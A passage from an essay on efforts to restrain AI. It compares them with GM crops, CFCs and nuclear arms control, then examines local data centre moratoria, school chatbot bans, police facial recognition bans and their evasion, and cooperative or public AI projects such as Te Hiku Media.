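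The protests were small, but they came at a favourable time. Mad cow disease had just shaken Europeans' trust in food regulators, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 made biotechnology seem unnatural, though neither involved modified maize. Green parties were in government in France and Germany. The break-in at Hugging Face could have a similar effect for AI, but so far its effect has been more visible among company leaders and employees than in street protests.

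Europeans also had very little to replace. Modified crops offered shoppers almost no benefit, and supermarkets could buy conventional soya and maize instead. A pause on new AI models would be similar in that users would keep the models they already had. But a European country could keep modified crops out of its own fields, whereas a ban on training AI in one country does not protect its people from a dangerous system built in another.

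Some activists destroyed experimental fields, which made trials more expensive and probably helped reduce their number from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Attacks on AI data centres would not work as well, because they would provoke a harsh response from governments that consider AI vital to national security and drive away the company employees who now support slower development.

In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in opposing a Harvard balloon project to study ways of reflecting sunlight. The university's advisers put the test on hold within weeks. Universities are more sensitive to such pressure than companies with billions of dollars at stake. Molecular biologists also restrained themselves in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for combining DNA. But Homeland Security News Wire's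 *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts scientific rivals with commercial ones, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are the best example of a profitable technology that governments phased out worldwide. They were important in refrigeration, but chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave them a timetable for cutting production. Public pressure and scientific evidence helped bring about the ban, and industry supplied most of the replacements. A company that had to stop training frontier models would have no equally obvious substitute to sell.

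These comparisons favour optimism, because failed protests are easier to forget than technologies that were restrained, and people write about the restrained ones afterwards, when the outcome may look inevitable. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged particular AI systems or the companies and agencies behind them. Success was often partial or reversible, and it depended partly on whether the institution had a viable alternative. An exam board can go back to human grading, but a government that fears a foreign superintelligence cannot return to an older method so easily.

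### The nuclear analogy

Nuclear arms control is the best-known model for controlling a dangerous technology by treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear weapons. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one main purpose. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, and private companies develop most AI. Experts also disagree about the dangers of AI more than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

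Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them learn from past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a copy of a nuclear institution would work for AI.

The favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most works that discuss an AI version also stress its limits, because the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules and AI changes much faster than nuclear technology. Many researchers therefore propose controlling chips, as governments control uranium and plutonium. One of them, Baker, concluded from the history of arms control that inspectors could do this if governments prepared the methods in time. But chips give off no radiation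 that would reveal their location, and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it.

The most useful warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Amodei's proposals invite a similar reaction, since he wants both a slowdown and tighter limits on the chips that China can buy. According to Alberto, the Chinese government called his September plan a "Cold War playbook".

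The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded, at least in part, where the Baruch Plan had failed. By then each superpower could destroy the other, so both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The treaty also promised countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the right to build weapons. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would similarly share the benefits of AI with states that accept limits on its development. PauseAI's demand for a pause does not by itself include such an offer.

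## Refusing AI in particular places: data centres, schools and police use

In November 2026 the city council of Boise, Idaho, stopped allowing the construction of very large data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that no company had applied to build one there. Nobody lost a job, and residents could keep using chatbots that ran on computers elsewhere.

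Taking away something people already rely on is harder than refusing something new, as the repeal of Prohibition showed. A town that turns down a data centre gives up tax revenue it does not yet depend on. Schools and police departments have a harder task, because many pupils already used chatbots, and some detectives already used facial recognition, when officials told them to stop. Still, a council can decide about its own land or police without waiting for a treaty, while campaigners who want to halt frontier training need one.

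### Counting the opposition to data centres

Most figures on American opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, a tracker maintained by the AI research firm 10a Labs, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. The tracker's researchers search local news, petitions, government filings and social media. Their first survey, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, ran to March 2025 and found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the number of groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in 49 states by March 2026.

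The first survey covered only the 28 states where the largest technology companies were planning big projects, so some of the early growth may reflect a wider search later. It also counted groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed a new power plant. But a doubling within three months is too fast for these details to explain much of the growth.

Counts of local data centre bans differ more. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a ban, three of them permanently, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. Active moratoria rose from 55 in April 2026 to 183 in August, according to a tracker described in Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*. Jefferson Public Radio reports more than 300 bans and moratoria combined. Most are pauses that give officials time to write standards,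 as Aton (2026) explains in *Coming to a county near you*.

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centre permits. In June its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts, along with efficiency goals and benefits for host communities. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order suspends state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts those that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. The pause lasts until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects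 that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

Voters have been even more hostile than officials. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 47 local measures on data centres that had gone to a vote in 2026 by 4 November. Voters chose tighter control in 46 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposed review requirement. Forty-one of the votes took place on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that day, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In most of the other votes, they apparently rejected proposals that would have helped developers.

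Voters prohibited less than these results suggest. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that several measures apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited time such as 180 days, and that state law often protects already approved projects. The places that voted were also not typical, since residents rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Even so, 77 percent of voters took the restrictive side, a share few campaigns achieve.

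### What the bans have stopped

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Press reports listed in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* put the figure for the next three months at $68 billion.

Such totals depend heavily on what counts as blocked. Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. If the developer then proposes something similar nearby, Data Center Watch counts that as a new project and keeps the old one on the list. The largest blocked project in its first survey was a $14 billion plan by the developer Tract in Goodyear, Arizona, which made up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion counted as blocked. Tract withdrew the plan in May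 2024 and announced a similar one near Buckeye, with the mayor's support, in August.

Many other projects might never have gone ahead. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only on the best site, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*. One property economist quoted there expects companies to build 180 of the 565 gigawatts they have planned. Shortages of chips, transformers and building materials also delay projects without local opponents. Hindustan Times' *The war on data centres is a bit fake* reported in August that the share of planned capacity delayed or cancelled had stayed near 10 percent for a year, while opposition grew enormously.

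The research firm SemiAnalysis checked moratoria against individual projects. It estimated that areas with moratoria contained about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but that only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. The rest already had permits, were outside the restricted area or would not need approval until the moratorium had ended (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). The estimate excluded Texas, where the state environmental regulator stopped issuing permits from September to 17 November.

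Texas matters more than New York because companies want to build far more there. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause in January. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that this would delay about 3 gigawatts. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and most of the difference would disappear within the following year. These forecasts come from firms that sell advice to the industry and its investors, but they agree with each other and with the steady 10 percent. The campaigns have won many legal victories but have so far barely slowed the growth of computing power.

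### Where refused projects go

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich has said that "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate" (Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*). Microsoft, for example, gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, but kept looking for another in the same county (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft cancels Wisconsin data center after community pushback*). In Kentucky, a developer opposed by a group with thousands of members proposed a smaller project on a different site in the same legislative district (Louisville Public Media, 2025). Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* (2026) finds that many developers are choosing less populated regions, partly to avoid opposition and partly because power costs less there.

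Nobody seems to have tracked where every refused data centre ended up, and doing so would be difficult. If a company applies in five counties, is refused by the first and builds in the second, the refusal has not necessarily moved the project, because the company might have chosen the second anyway. But data centres do not need to be near their users, so little stops a developer from going elsewhere. Opponents of nuclear power had an easier task in this respect, because a small country with only one planned reactor could block all nuclear construction there by refusing it.

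Relocating a project can also distribute its harms more unequally. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of Georgia, found that wealthier neighbourhoods can organise quickly and block a project, while poorer and minority communities may end up with the noise and traffic. Refusing a project doesn't fully protect a town either. Neighbouring towns often share a grid, so a data centre twenty miles away can still raise the town's electricity bills, while the tax revenue goes elsewhere.

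A town that refuses a data centre mainly gives up those taxes. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) quotes a Wisconsin mayor who worries about the local high school and roads without development, and an Oklahoma official who expects the school district to gain most from planned data centres. Jobs are a weaker argument, since a large data centre in Georgia typically employs only 30 to 60 people full-time. Studies cited in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) find, though, that private employment in a county rises by 3.5 to 5 percent over the five or six years after its first large data centre opens, with bigger gains in construction. The benefits depend heavily on how developed the local economy already is.

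A few places have chosen another use for the site of a proposed data centre. In February 2026 hundreds of people gathered at the city hall of New Brunswick, New Jersey, where the council voted unanimously to remove data centres from a redevelopment plan and restore the public park it had originally promised. The park doesn't replace the function of a data centre, but it gives residents a reason to defend the decision if a developer returns.

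### The charge of self-interest

Critics say these campaigns are ordinary NIMBYism ("not in my backyard"), in which people accept that society needs something but want it built near someone else. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that data centres get the same reaction as solar farms and blocks of flats. Polling partly supports this view. Americans are divided about AI in general, but 71 percent oppose a data centre in their own area. Other critics claim that national environmental groups are paying for campaigns that appear to be local.

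Opposition to data centres extends well beyond people protecting the value of their own houses. In one survey, only 8 percent of opponents lived near a data centre (Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one*, 2026). As an answer to the charge of self-interest, this is less convincing than it sounds, since people who have kept data centres out of their neighbourhood would also not live near one. A better answer is that many of the harms are real. In Coweta County, Georgia, the power company moved to take about 300 properties by compulsory purchase for a transmission line to one project.

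Campaigners in Black communities reply differently, saying that developers put polluting industry in their neighbourhoods because residents there have the least power to refuse it. They say these residents are asking for the say that richer places have always had. Capital B traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. This is a strong argument for giving poor districts a veto, but it doesn't show that the country needs fewer data centres. If every district used its veto, companies would build in whichever one eventually gave in.

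### Making data centres pay

Most politicians who won in November had promised to make data centres pay their own costs, not to stop them. In July a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act. The act would have regulators charge large data centres for the grid improvements they need, instead of spreading the cost across everyone's bills. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) lists laws to protect electricity customers in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey. Pennsylvania requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local consent before they receive state permits. Other states want to end tax exemptions for data centres (Fortune, 2026).

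Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, will make owners who sign power contracts from January 2027 commit to 14 years of payments. They must also put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, which could mean $150 million for a 100-megawatt project before it opens. Rystad Energy expects such rules to have a more lasting effect than the moratoria, mainly by driving out speculators who reserve power for data centres they may never build.

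Like Gothenburg's spirits company, these rules let the trade continue but change what its owners can earn from it. They address the complaint about bills, though Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that economists still disagree about how much data centres have contributed to rising prices. They do little for people who object to the noise or to AI itself. A pause can help to get such rules written, which was the plan in Seattle. The city council passed a one-year moratorium in June after residents sent more than 96,000 emails, and campaigners are using the year to press for permanent rules on water, energy and community benefits (Truthdig's *The Data Center Backlash Uniting America*).

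### Schools

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced limits on pupils' use of generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce text or images on request). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers pupils of all ages.

Both districts had tried this before, blocking ChatGPT on school networks within weeks of its release in late 2022. New York lifted its block after about four months, and its schools chancellor, David Banks, blamed the original decision on "knee-jerk fear". Los Angeles went further and paid a start-up called AllHere to build a chatbot for pupils and their parents. The chatbot launched in March 2024, and AllHere collapsed within a few months. So the district had tested one kind of replacement, a chatbot under public control, and found that it depended on a private supplier with very little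 money.

Schools can enforce a ban fairly well during the school day, because they control their own networks and laptops, and both districts now restrict mobile phones. Homework is harder to control, because a district has no power over a pupil's computer at home, and companies have built AI into ordinary search engines and word processors. Software designed to detect AI writing is a poor substitute for supervision. When Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven such programs in 2023, the programs wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language. Teachers who want to know what pupils can do alone will probably have to set more of the writing in class.

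What pupils lose when a school bans a chatbot depends on how they were using it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without one, but did 17 percent worse in a later exam that neither group could use it for. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did no clear harm to exam results. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot had used it to do the work they were supposed to learn from, and a school doesn't need to replace that use.

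The second version was more useful because it gave individual help to pupils who might have had nobody to ask. Human tutors do this very well. A review of 96 randomised trials by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found that tutoring raised test scores by 0.37 standard deviations on average, a large effect for a school programme. But intensive tutoring often costs more than a thousand dollars per pupil each year. Without tutoring at school, the default replacement is whatever each family can provide, which may be a private tutor, a chatbot at home or nothing.

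Both districts could act without solving this problem because the older methods were still available. Teachers had taught without chatbots until a few years earlier, and the textbooks still existed. Those methods will be less available in ten years if new teachers have trained with AI and publishers have stopped printing the exercises. It is too early to know whether either limit will last longer than the first ones did.

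### Facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to compare a face in an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs such as those taken at arrests. Opponents fear that it will let the authorities track anyone who walks down a street. They also point to faulty matches. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family because of one, and most of the other people known to have been wrongly arrested this way are also Black.

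In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. More than a dozen others followed, most within two years.

| Place | Limit adopted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | Kept; police asked other agencies to run searches |
| Oakland | July 2019 | Kept |
| Boston | June 2020 | Kept |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Loosened in 2021 for cases of child sexual exploitation |
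| New Orleans | December 2020 | Loosened in July 2022, then evaded |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | Kept |
| Virginia (local police) | July 2021 | Loosened in July 2022 |

Bans on police use of facial recognition did not always end it. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times since the city's ban, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had restricted the technology in 2020, received results from a neighbouring department at least 13 times. These numbers are small, but they include only searches that left a record.

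In 2021, the Minneapolis city council banned police use of facial recognition without providing a replacement, and met little resistance. Residents who called for help would still get an officer. But later that year, voters rejected a proposal to replace the police department itself.

### New Orleans

New Orleans police denied using facial recognition until November 2020, when they admitted sending pictures to a state intelligence centre for analysis. The city council banned the practice the next month. Killings had risen from about 120 in 2019 to about 200 in 2020, so demand for crime control was not enough to prevent the ban.

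Violent crime helped to undo New Orleans's ban on police use of facial recognition. By 2022 the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country, and the mayor and police chief asked for the technology back. In July the council voted 4 to 2 to allow searches in investigations of violent crime. Detectives would need a supervisor's approval, state analysts would run the searches, and a match alone would not justify an arrest. The police also had to report their searches to the council.

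Those reports showed that the change had done little to make New Orleans safer in a year with more than 260 killings. *Politico* found that officers made 19 requests in roughly the first year. Analysts completed 15 of them, nearly all for Black suspects. Nine produced no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and police made one arrest.

Meanwhile officers had begun using a faster system run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit headed by a former police officer. Project NOLA has thousands of cameras around the city, and about 200 of them could recognise faces. From early 2023 the system compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. The 2022 rules allowed searches for a particular suspect in a violent crime, but not live scanning of crowds. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed the arrangement and linked it to dozens of arrests, most of which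 the police had left out of their reports. Some of the arrests were for non-violent offences. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts a month before the story appeared. Council members then considered a law to permit the alerts.

Fear of crime explains the timing of the New Orleans council's vote in 2022, but not much else about these reversals. If unmet demand for crime control had caused them, other cities where killings surged should have dropped their bans too. Killings in Oakland rose from fewer than 80 in 2019 to more than 120 in 2021, and in Minneapolis they roughly doubled, from 48 to more than 90, but both cities kept their bans. New Orleans went on receiving live alerts as killings fell, and considered legalising the alerts after a year with about 125 killings, fewer than half the peak. Virginia loosened its law after control of the governorship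 and one legislative chamber had changed hands.

Easy access explains the evasion better. San Francisco and Austin officers could ask friendly agencies for help, and in New Orleans a state centre and a private camera network both offered the service for free. The bans applied to city departments and mostly relied on them to report on themselves. An independent inspector with access to officers' phones and emails might have preserved the New Orleans rules without a replacement for the banned technology.

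Facial recognition may still do some good. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that violent crime fell further in those whose police adopted it, though these cities may also have modernised their policing in other ways. There is also evidence for alternatives. In Oakland, the Ceasefire programme brought police, social workers and community leaders together to approach the small number of men most likely to shoot or be shot. Anthony Braga and colleagues estimated that it reduced gun killings by about 31 percent. The city let the programme weaken around the time of the pandemic and later revived it. The campaigners against facial recognition had not built Ceasefire, but it came much closer than a ban or a camera to providing what residents wanted from the police.

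### Building other kinds of AI

Some critics of the large AI companies want to supply AI themselves. Trebor Scholz, a scholar at The New School in New York, coined the term "platform cooperativism" in 2014 for online services owned by their workers or users, and has since extended the idea to AI. A cooperative's members could decide what data to collect, and could split any income from the model. Advocates of public AI want governments and universities to provide models the way they provide libraries.

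READ-COOP, in Innsbruck, Austria, is one of the more successful cooperatives. It grew out of a research project that received about €8 million from the European Union, and it has more than 200 member-owners, mainly archives, libraries and universities. Its program Transkribus reads old handwriting. Historians use it widely because for years no large company offered anything as good for such a small market.

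Public models are more general but have fewer users. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with its training data and methods open to inspection. The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to a similar project, GPT-NL. The largest American technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, which is about one Dutch grant every ten minutes. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, and no public or cooperative model has come close. These models are useful to researchers and to governments that cannot send data abroad, but they have not drawn many people away from the companies.

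The AI Resist List, a public database that opened in May 2026, gathers smaller efforts. The journalist Karen Hao created it with several research groups, including the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. Molnar (2026), in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, reports that the team contacted all but one of the groups before listing them, and that nearly six in ten entries tied to a region come from outside the rich West. The list sorts its entries under four headings, "resisting", "refusing", "reclaiming" and "reimagining", so lawsuits and boycotts appear beside attempts to build something. Molnar belongs to one of the organisations behind the list, so her account is sympathetic.

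Many of the entries improve conditions within the industry. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, whose nearly 900 members prepare the examples that AI systems learn from, campaigns for fair contracts. A Japanese union won a settlement after petitioning to make IBM disclose the data its AI used in setting pay. Other entries are meant to make people think. In Quilicura, a suburb of Santiago in Chile with several data centres, residents spent 12 hours answering questions in place of a chatbot. They dealt with 25,000 questions, slightly fewer than ChatGPT was receiving every second by mid-2025.

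Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has built a speech-recognition tool from recordings of te reo Māori. In 2018 it asked speakers of the language to record themselves reading aloud, and about 2,500 people produced more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It refused to let technology companies have the recordings. The government later granted the broadcaster NZ$13 million over seven years. Ruth and Meyers, who both worked on the list, present the tool in *Tech Futures* (2026) as an example of AI that rests on a community's consent.

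Te Hiku succeeded where the temperance coffee houses mostly failed, probably because it faced less competition. It served people the large companies had neglected and offered something those companies could not, control by the speakers themselves. That advantage may not keep users forever, because OpenAI's speech-recognition model has included Māori since 2022. Ruth and Meyers also mention a school in Hong Kong that is trying to avoid the largest companies' products by using services such as Pixelfed, an open-source alternative to Instagram. A school can require its pupils to switch in class, but their friends elsewhere will still be on Instagram.
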